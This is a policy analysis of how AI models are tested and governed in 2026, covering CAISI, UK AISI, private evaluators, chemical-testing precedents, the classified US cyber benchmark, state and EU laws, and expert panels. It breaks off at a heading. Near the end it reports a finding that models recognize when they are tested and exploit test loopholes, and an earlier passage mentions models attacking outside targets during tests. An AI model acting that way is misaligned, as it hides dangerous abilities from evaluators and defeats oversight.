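In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials thought the executive order had given other agencies work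 that CAISI was already doing.

Testers have decent reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, and a developer may share more if it knows its model's weaknesses will stay private. Neither reason requires withholding every report, because a tester can leave out technical details, as UK AISI often does.

ABC News overstated the case in November when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the center's work since June includes three assessments of Chinese models, one of them joint with UK AISI. The list also has advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

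The list contains no report on a new American model, but CAISI had published none before June either. The last listed joint pre-deployment test with the British institute dates from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. So the June order may have changed less than the headlines suggested, unless CAISI had reports on American models ready to publish, which outsiders can't know.

Enough remains public for other scientists to criticize the center's methods, and the consultation on uplift gives them a formal way to do so. But they cannot check how the center applies those methods to the models that most Americans use. Readers abroad may also doubt the fairness of a program whose published results concern only China's models. The center would then lose what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy, even if each test is sound.

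### Moving closer to the White House

The administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites an October 12 report by the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job.

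In November, two anonymous former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two accounts may describe the same change.

People who favor the arrangement say it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support them, since CAISI's tests apparently counted for little when the government restricted Anthropic's models. Testers are right to keep some distance from officials, but they don't inform decisions if they are absent when those decisions are made. If the center's staff had worked beside Cairncross, they could have told him within hours how the Amazon finding compared with what other models could do.

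Critics fear that officials will politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but Cairncross, who would supervise some of the center's staff, had already helped to stop its reports.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) treats people as accountable only if others can see what they do, make them justify it, and impose consequences. The White House can now do all three to CAISI. Scientists outside the government can see and question CAISI's methods, but they cannot see the main results. On Guston's theory, a body can tolerate political intrusion if science has a matching influence on politics. Politics has intruded on CAISI, but there was little sign in June that science had influenced politics in return.

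The informality is a problem in itself because a phone call leaves a congressional committee much less to ask for later than a written procedure does. If a director has to send a report to the White House under a written procedure, the committee can ask for the report and for any changes that officials requested.

### The British institute's closeness and dependence

UK AISI is also close to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. If closeness alone corrupted a testing body, UK AISI should show signs of it.

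So far it shows few. The institute kept publishing results for American models in 2026, and in August it disclosed that models in its own tests had attacked outside targets. The main difference from CAISI seems to be that British testers have gained a route to ministers through closeness without losing their public audience. That could change if Leung one day has a finding that reflects badly on a policy she advised on. No public case yet shows what the institute would do then.

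The institute's weaker point is access to models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute. The episode showed that a developer can leave testers out without legal penalty, though no public evidence suggests that Anthropic did so to punish them. Developers have a reason to cooperate, since customers and officials are more likely to believe a tester the company doesn't control. That reason is weaker for a company whose models already sell well.

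In a short-lived request that month, the White House asked to examine new American models before the British testers did. This showed that UK AISI also depends on the US government, which does not pay the institute or use it as an agent but could cut off its supply of models by speaking to two companies. Guston's theory does not account for such a party. British ministers can protect the institute's budget and its freedom to publish, but they cannot make an American company hand over a model that the White House wants to see first.

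The two governments also need each other's testers to some extent. They have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, and their joint report on Kimi K3 is more convincing to a skeptical reader than one from CAISI alone would have been. Kimi K3 was easier to test jointly because it is an open model, so neither institute needed an American company's consent.

### Who pays the private evaluators?

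Private evaluators don't answer to a minister, but some rely on philanthropic donors who worry about AI. Leicht credits those donations with sustaining evaluators in the field's early years. They paid for work on distant dangers that no commercial customer would have ordered.

He objects that the same sources often also fund policy groups that present themselves as independent and campaign for governments to rely on evaluations. In effect, these groups lobby for work that would go to testing bodies with the same funders. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous could sensibly fund both testing and advocacy, so the link does not imply bad faith. But a legislator who hears a policy group recommend compulsory testing would want to know about the shared funding, and opponents of regulation will readily point it out.

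One conflict of interest arose over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, was involved in drafting the bill and also in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says the conflict was eventually resolved, but by then the bill had arguably lost a lot of political support because of it.

Journalism about the testing bodies has similar ties. Transformer, whose main funder is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, published an article in favor of a stronger CAISI. The article quotes an expert who borrows an idea from Coefficient Giving's public policy director, and it discloses the funding. The overlap reflects how few organizations fund work in this field.

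Shared funding could affect which dangers evaluators study and how they describe a borderline result, though it cannot change how many tasks a model completes. The best check is whether an evaluator publishes findings that count against its donors' fears. METR did so in 2026, when it published the fairly reassuring account of the laboratory trial with novices.

Some evaluators also sell to the industry, which gives them a reason not to offend developers. Scale AI, for example, sells them training data, but working with CAISI on a public chemistry benchmark makes it harder for the company to tilt the results toward a particular customer.

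### Access and the right to publish

Developers decide which private evaluators see a model before release, so they can favor findings that suit them without asking anyone to lie. A company can invite a team known for striking demonstrations of capability if it wants to look powerful, or a team that specializes in testing filters if it wants to look safe.

A developer that controls access to a model can also control what testers publish about it. Anyone can subscribe to a released model and publish what they find, but a developer can give testers access to an unreleased model only if they agree to let it approve their report. If the developer withholds approval, the public may never learn that the test happened. A published evaluation is therefore more informative when the evaluator says who could have changed or blocked it.

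Some arrangements give an outsider more freedom. Anthropic let METR read its unredacted August risk report, so METR could tell the public how close the company had come to its threshold for AI research. METR still depended on Anthropic for the data behind its calculation.

Leicht wants to separate the people who carry out evaluations from those who argue that governments should require them. Evaluators would become ordinary, less mission-driven companies. Government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and choose the tests. This would deal with the lobbying conflict and take the choice of test away from developers. But evaluators would then have a reason to please whoever hired them. If that were CAISI, which has an acting director and an informal line to the White House, political pressure could reach the private testers too.

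## How does a test become part of regulation?

Chemical companies choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so these laboratories, like private AI evaluators, have a reason to please their customers. Regulators in dozens of countries nevertheless accept the test results. This became reasonable only after a large fraud and several years of rule-writing.

### Science with a deadline

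Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, gave the best-known account of this kind of testing in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise American agencies. She called it "regulatory science" to distinguish it from ordinary research. According to Nerlich (2014), Jasanoff had earlier called it "policy-relevant science", and the phrase "regulatory science" had already appeared in a 1986 book on cancer policy. Liora Salter called much the same thing "mandated science". *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* explains that Salter studied committees that review literature much as researchers do, but that have to make a recommendation on a pressing question.

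The first two columns below follow a contrast that Jasanoff drew in the book. The third adds government testing of AI models.

| | Academic research | Regulatory science | Government AI testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original, significant findings | Answers that a regulator needs | Answers that officials and developers need |
| Time allowed | Open-ended | Set by law or politics, often 90 days to four years | Usually days or weeks |
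| Product | Published papers | Study reports and data, often unpublished | Public write-ups, private advice, classified assessments |
| Reviewers | Other researchers | Agencies, courts, legislators, the press | Mostly officials and developers |
| Standard of proof | Methods that peers accept | Approved protocols and legal tests such as "substantial evidence" | None agreed |

An agency with a statutory deadline has to make a decision, while a university toxicologist can leave a question open for ten years. If the agency waits for better data, the product's market status usually stays the same in the meantime. *The Epistemic Policies of Anti-Ageing Medicines in the European Union* adds that regulatory scientists answer to more non-scientists than academic researchers do, and spend more of their time evaluating existing studies.

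Jasanoff argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that this double accountability makes the work easy to attack. A scientist can object that a study is weak, and a lawyer can object that the agency broke its own procedure or passed off a policy choice as a fact. Every study has flaws. Hardly anyone gains by looking for them in a routine academic paper, but a company about to lose a product has a financial reason to pay people to find every one.

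Scientific review can keep a regulator from acting on a test result, as it did with Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree until they ripened. In 1985 the EPA proposed to ban Alar, relying on academic studies in which mice had developed tumors. The agency's scientific advisers found the studies inadequate, so the EPA left Alar on the market and ordered the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run new ones. Early results in 1989 also pointed to tumors, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on American food that year. The Commerce Department faced no such review in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models within a day of hearing about Amazon's finding.

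Companies also produce much of the evidence themselves. Michaels (2007), in *Preface*, notes that parties trying to influence regulation or lawsuits increasingly conduct the research, and that advocates cite it when it suits them. Henry and Conrad (2007), who worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade group, replied to this worry at the same conference. In *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, they argue that people should judge such studies by the same standards as any others, including laboratory practice rules, peer review and disclosure of who paid. Their employer would benefit if regulators agreed, but the argument has some force because those standards exist largely to make a study credible whatever its sponsor wanted.

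### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories once performed more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became suspicious of the laboratory's study of an arthritis drug. Investigators found invented data, and animals recorded as dead in one place and alive in another. Technicians had marked animals "TBD" when they were too badly decomposed to examine. Government auditors reviewed 867 of the company's studies and judged 618, or 71%, invalid. A jury convicted three former managers in 1983.

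Agencies had relied on these studies when they allowed drugs and pesticides onto the market. They had mostly read the final reports, which looked fine, and had seldom asked for the underlying records.

New Zealand and Denmark had introduced rules on "good laboratory practice" in 1972, and after the scandal the FDA wrote its own, which took effect in 1979. The rules mainly concern how studies are carried out. A laboratory must write a protocol before it starts a study, make one named scientist responsible for it, and keep the raw data and specimens. It must also have a quality assurance unit whose members don't work on the studies they check, and it must let inspectors in.

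Those rules made it possible to check a study, but a company selling in ten countries might still have had to repeat it for each one. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted shared test guidelines and an agreement on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the guideline and good laboratory practice, regulators in the others have to accept the study for their own assessments. They can still interpret the results differently, so one country can ban a chemical that another allows on the same evidence. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

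Fraud continued on a smaller scale. In March 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, a Texas company, over falsified data that chemical firms had used to win approval for pesticides. Craven became the first American chemical testing laboratory to face charges after the good practice rules came in. But under those rules, a laboratory that cheated now had to forge a whole set of records that an inspector might ask to see.

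### What a standard test gains and loses

The OECD guideline for cancer studies in rodents calls for at least 50 animals of each sex at each dose, with three doses and an untreated group for comparison. A rat study normally lasts two years. Because the guideline sets out the design, a company knows beforehand what will satisfy a regulator, the regulator can compare one chemical with another, and a court can see whether the laboratory followed the guideline. The company also loses most of its freedom to design a test that its product is likely to pass.

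But a standard test also locks in some awkward compromises. If a dose gives cancer to one animal in a hundred, a group of 50 will show no cases about 60% of the time. Laboratories therefore use doses far above what people encounter. Regulators then estimate the effects at lower doses, which is the step a company's lawyers usually challenge.

A standard test also works badly for a danger unlike those it was designed to detect. Some chemicals imitate hormones and may do harm at low doses in ways the older tests could miss. In 2008, when the FDA drafted an assessment of one of these chemicals, bisphenol A, it relied mainly on two large industry-funded studies that had followed good laboratory practice. It gave much less weight to the many academic studies that reported low-dose effects. Critics objected that good laboratory practice shows that a laboratory kept honest records, but not that its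 test could have detected the harm. Evidence that a test can detect the harm is also the main thing missing from Henry and Conrad's list. The FDA had some reason to give the academic studies less weight, because many were small and other laboratories could not always reproduce them. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, and other regulators still dispute the method it used.

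New test guidelines come slowly. Congress told the EPA in 1996 to screen chemicals for hormonal effects, and the OECD adopted its guideline for one of the basic rat tests in 2007, a gap longer than GPT models have existed. In interviews reported in *Exploring experiences of the regulatory toxicology system*, participants said one of regulators' goals was to avoid legal and scientific challenges, which favors tests that have already survived such challenges. One interviewee said the mission of science was to explore new places and "not to use existing protocols and three doses".

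Publishing tests also causes a problem for AI that it doesn't cause for chemicals. The OECD can publish its chemical tests for anyone to use because a chemical behaves the same way whether or not the test is public. If an AI testing body publishes its tasks, they can end up in a model's training data, and the scores then mean less. Developers may also replace a model within months, while a chemical stays the same throughout a two-year study. An AI regulator who copied the chemical system exactly would soon have public tests that measured very little.

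### The classified American benchmark

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a classified cyber benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the benchmark, and the NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, and the developer gives the government 30 days of access before other trusted partners, the terms of that access must protect confidentiality and intellectual property.

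The Federal Register text lists NIST among the bodies to consult on the overall process, but not on the shorter list of those the NSA director consults about the threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also points out that the head of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, makes the final determination.

The wording is somewhat unclear about what the director determines. Read strictly, the sentence covers only where the threshold lies, and the order says only that developers engage "the Federal Government" on whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators assume the director decides both. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*, for example, says the director makes the final decision on whether a given model meets the threshold. The unpublished framework may resolve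 the question.

The White House said on August 3 that this framework was complete. Its benchmarks and threshold are classified, and officials have also kept the framework itself private, although it is unclassified. One official said the government had no duty to publicize a document merely because it was unclassified (The Next Web, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) reports that officials largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In mid-October, Conner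 (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still could not establish which models the framework covers.

A chemical company knows the test and can run it itself before spending money on an application, whereas an AI developer may not even know the threshold, because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". The order also says it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. That protects the NSA from the legal challenges Jasanoff described, but outsiders also find an agency's mistakes through those challenges.

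Conner's employer, the left-leaning Center for American Progress, goes further. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), it argues that after the June export controls no developer can treat a government request as optional. The think tank worries about abuse, such as an administration naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other's, though nobody has reported anything like that. It wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

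### Secrecy and outside assessors

There is a good case for keeping the tasks themselves secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and realistic hacking tasks may draw on flaws that someone could still exploit. A published threshold might also reveal to foreign governments which attacks the United States thinks it cannot stop.

The case for keeping the rest secret is weaker. An examination board keeps its questions secret until the day of the exam but publishes the syllabus and the grounds for appeal. The White House could similarly publish how many attempts a model gets, how much computing budget the testers allow, and what a developer can do if it thinks the result is wrong. When the order came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said that confidence in it would depend on balancing transparency, congressional oversight and national security. Secrecy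 also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the NSA director both setting the standard and deciding who meets it. An agency that does both has nobody with the right expertise to catch its errors. If the benchmark is too easy, or if the testers elicit one model's abilities better than another's, the people who made the mistake will also be the ones checking for it.

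To solve the problem without revealing the secrets, the Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors. Centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already have secure buildings and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Restrictions on their outside work mean they do not depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services for the US government. Separately, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

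Adding a second assessor would be a real improvement, because another set of technical staff would see the benchmark. But the research centers would be more independent of developers than of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Industrial Bio-Test's customers paid for its studies, and here the customer would be the government. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money but thinks both are manageable. Thirty days is already short, so the assessors would probably do better to examine the benchmark in advance than to repeat every test.

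### Duties to evaluate in Europe and the states

The American framework is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. No standardized protocols existed when the duty took effect in August 2025, but independent experts had drafted a Code of Practice to fill the gap.

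A developer that signs the Code agrees to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It defines its own tiers of capability, says what level of risk it will accept, and sends a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act.

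The EU's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to a survey of AI policy by the training company Enterprise DNA (2026). The European Commission can now run its own evaluation, fine a developer, or require it to withdraw a model.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The full requirements apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also summarize the test results and how much outsiders were involved. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could be fined for inventing a result even if its model were harmless.

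New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and dropped the ban.

| | US cyber framework | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
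|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers evaluate? | No | Yes | Indirectly, through their published frameworks | Much as in California |
| Who sets the threshold? | NSA director | The developer, within the Code | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the results? | Agencies and, "as appropriate", developers | The AI Office, with some published summaries | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
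| Largest fine | None in the order | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Timing | Complete in August 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

Congress could still override the two states. A bill to suspend conflicting state laws for three years had stalled in the House by August, according to Enterprise DNA.

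None of these laws sets a score that a model must stay below. Governments that can compel testing have let developers choose the thresholds, and the only threshold that a government sets itself is part of a voluntary program. California's law is the closest to good laboratory practice, since it punishes dishonesty about a test and barely regulates the result. But it doesn't give the state a general power to inspect the raw records, which is what made dishonesty hard to hide under the chemical rules.

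### NIST's measurement guidance

If a law refers to "standardized" tests, someone has to write the standards. In January 2026 CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing an automated benchmark to fit a stated purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

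Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that benchmarks almost always measure accuracy, whereas engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants also measure reliability. The Princeton group divides reliability into four parts: whether a model does the same thing each time, whether it handles small changes, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. The researchers had run 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 500 times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could still make a model fail.

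The group was thinking of ordinary users, who want a system that works every time, but an attacker needs it to work only once, so an unreliable model can still be dangerous. The distinction between kinds of failure is still useful for dangerous capability evaluations. Suppose two models each succeed in 70% of attempts across a set of hacking tasks. The first always fails the same 30% of tasks, and the second fails at random. An attacker who tries every task three times will still complete 70% of them with the first model but about 97% with the second. A regulator who saw only the average scores would treat the two models alike. The group recommends running every task several times and reporting the results task by task.

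A companion document, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, according to ExecutiveGov. If a law applies at 75% and a model reliably answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the model is over the threshold on that question set. But if the law means questions of that kind in general, and the 100 are a random sample of them, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so the developer could argue that the model's true accuracy may be below the threshold. If the law doesn't specify which accuracy it means, that decision is left to a court.

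NIST is also drafting a framework to help organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes. That suits a hospital choosing software, but results from a hundred custom tests would be hard to compare. The OECD made the opposite tradeoff, using one test for everyone and accepting a poorer fit to unusual cases.

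On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest draft, which covers measuring uplift and is open for comment until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Shared rules would be especially valuable here, because the two biology studies that seemed to disagree had no guideline on whether to count written protocols or finished laboratory work.

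A government can press companies to follow even voluntary guidance by buying only from those that do. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the US government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. An agency can refuse to buy a product on weaker evidence than it would need to ban it.

### Can the tests carry legal consequences?

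How much settled science a regulation needs depends on the consequence it attaches to a test. A duty to run tests, keep the transcripts and let an inspector read them needs very little. The FDA's laboratory rules worked in much the same way for studies of every kind, including ones that later turned out to be poorly designed.

Agencies required data before testing standards existed, and Industrial Bio-Test gave them false data, which they trusted. The requirement also gave governments something to audit, and the audits led to the standards. People sometimes cite the case as a reason to wait for standards before requiring data, but the agencies' mistake was trusting the reports without checking them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating a system card as proof that the tests behind it were sound.

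Tests need to be more reliable when a rule depends on their results. A success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. A law that requires stronger safeguards once a model completes a difficult attack would therefore have fairly firm evidence behind it, provided that somebody has read the transcript and ruled out cheating. A law that allowed a model to be released because it failed would need a standard for how much effort testers must make, and nobody has agreed on one. A NIST report lists testing methods among the areas where AI standards are urgently needed.

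A narrow miss on a single score would be the weakest basis for a penalty. The developer could hire its own testers, give the model a different computing budget or number of attempts, and present a different score in court, and both scores might have been obtained honestly. In a chemical case, a judge could ask which laboratory had followed the guideline, but in a case under the EU's AI Act, the judge would first have to work out what "the state of the art" was on the day of the test, probably from experts paid by the two sides.

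## What do expert panels add to test results?

When two sets of paid experts disagree about a test, a judge has to decide which to believe, usually without the training to do so. Governments often give this kind of problem to an assessment panel, a group of experts who judge what the evidence shows for a decision.

An expert panel would be well suited to interpreting the two biology studies that seemed to conflict. One found that AI models helped novices write protocols, and the other found no clear sign that they helped novices finish the laboratory work. A panel could decide how much weight each result deserves, for instance by asking whether writing the protocol or carrying it out is harder for a real attacker. It could then say how sure it is, as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does when it calls a result "likely" only if it puts the probability at 66% or more. It could also explain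 what its answer means for someone deciding whether to release a model without filters. These tasks require judgement rather than new measurements, so a lot depends on who the members are and what they are asked.

### Acid rain and ozone

Most research on panels comes from environmental policy. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Mitchell, Clark and colleagues concluded that most large assessments have little direct effect on what governments do. The book came out of the same research program as Cash and colleagues' work on salience, credibility and legitimacy, and adds that different audiences judge those qualities differently. A report can satisfy the scientists who wrote it while officials in another country find it irrelevant or think it serves someone else's agenda. Mitchell and colleagues therefore treat an assessment more as a long conversation than as a report. Officials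 who helped frame the questions are more likely to use the answers, and much of an assessment's influence comes years later, after it has changed how people think about the problem.

The American acid rain program is the standard example of a good assessment that came too late for the decision it was meant to inform. Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980 and gave it ten years. It spent roughly $500 million, and much of its research was excellent. But its main report came out in 1991, after President George H. W. Bush had signed the law that cut power plants' sulfur emissions in November 1990.

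Legislators had managed without the half-billion-dollar report. In 1983 a National Research Council committee had concluded that acid deposition over eastern North America falls roughly in proportion to emissions, which was most of what legislators needed to know to choose a target. Some people who worked on the program have argued that its interim findings and private briefings reached Washington in time. That may be true, but it would mean the program influenced legislators through those exchanges rather than through the report.

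The ozone assessments were better timed. An international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization appeared in 1986, while governments were negotiating over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. The governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year. In March 1988 another panel reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had declined by 1.7% to 3% since 1969. Nine days later DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

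The protocol also requires governments to review their controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels beforehand. The experts therefore know when the next decision is due, and governments expect a report before it. One panel covers technology and has included engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who could say which substitutes worked. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gave these technology panels much of the credit for later, stricter controls.

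Besides the difference in timing, ozone was an easier problem than AI. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. A panel on AI could copy the four-year cycle, but it would not have those conditions, and four years would be much too long.

### The pull toward agreement

Panels also tend to understate some dangers. In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that panel members feel strong pressure to agree publicly, since a divided panel looks as if it doesn't know the answer. Members also worry about being accused of alarmism. The easiest way to agree is to say only what nobody disputes, which tends to leave out the dangers that scientists understand least.

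The IPCC's 2007 report, for example, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. Its authors could not agree on how fast the ice sheets might slide into the ocean, so they left future acceleration of the ice out of the range and said so in the text. Many readers still took 59 centimeters as the worst case. The 2013 report, which included some of this acceleration, gave 26 to 82 centimeters for about the same period.

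Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend that panels describe their disagreements instead of aiming for consensus. The drawback is that advocates can quote any minority view. But a panel that had to agree on the two biology studies might well settle on "models may provide some help to novices", which all its members could accept but which would be too vague to be useful.

It is less clear that an AI panel would err toward the same kind of caution. Climate scientists had spent decades under attack for exaggerating. Some AI researchers think the technology could kill everyone and others think the danger is mostly marketing, so a panel's bias would depend a good deal on its mix of members.

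### A vote on a set question

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unsure about a drug, it can call an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives. The company and the FDA's own staff each present their analysis in public, and the members usually vote on a question the agency has written. The vote count shows how divided the members are. The FDA then makes its own decision.

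The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) looked at 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with the committee 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found disagreement 12% of the time. The FDA approved nearly every new drug that the committees favored and about a third of those they opposed. The two studies cover different products and decisions, so the gap in disagreement rates isn't very surprising.

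The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how much the wording of the question matters. Only one of two identical large trials had favored the drug. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it removed a brain protein that might be linked to the disease, a ground the committee had not voted on. Three committee members resigned, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

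The committee did not stop the approval, but anyone could see that the agency had departed from its advice and ask why. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, no outside panel had voted, so officials had no panel advice to account for.

### Two international panels on AI

AI has two standing international panels, and neither resembles a drug committee.

Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for the first panel, which produces the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, chairs the panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, appeared in February. More than 30 people wrote it and had full discretion over the text. An advisory panel of government nominees gave only technical feedback.

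The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Synthesize evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its emerging risks and how to manage them | Synthesize research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military |
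| Who chooses the people | The chair leads an independent writing team; governments nominate advisers | The secretary-general proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| May it recommend policy? | It makes no specific recommendations | No; its reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Output | A full report about once a year, with shorter updates | A summary report every year |
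| Role in evaluations | Reviews tests that others have run | No testing role in its mandate |

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* highlights a related complaint that developers often keep key information to themselves.

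This is useful to an official who has just read a reassuring system card, but it is a judgement about testing in general and doesn't show how far to trust that particular card. An annual report also cannot keep up with new models. The February edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour. Within months, Mythos Preview was completing cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) know about the problem, and in October 2025 they published the first of a series of shorter updates between editions.

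The *International AI Safety Report* handles disagreement better than the assessments in *Discerning Experts* did. Its first edition (2025) states that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The writing group for the second edition (2026) included Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had argued in print over whether governments should wait for more evidence before regulating. That edition describes the question as an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. It does not say how to resolve the dilemma, and its rule against recommendations would make that difficult.

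The rule against telling governments what to legislate helps the report keep their support. China and Britain both nominated advisers, and they would hardly have supported it otherwise. In Pielke's terms, the rule makes the writers science arbiters more than honest brokers.

Independence is harder to ensure, because UK AISI supplies part of the report's secretariat and also runs some of the tests that a report like this has to assess. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their involvement is probably worth the risk to independence, since they can catch mistakes and the writers could reject any comment.

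The bigger gap is in US support. The United States was not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, and it cast one of the two votes against the UN panel's members. Most of the leading developers are American, and every government intervention in a model's release in 2026 was also American. Both panels may do good work and still have little influence on the officials whose decisions matter most.

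### Two weeks in November

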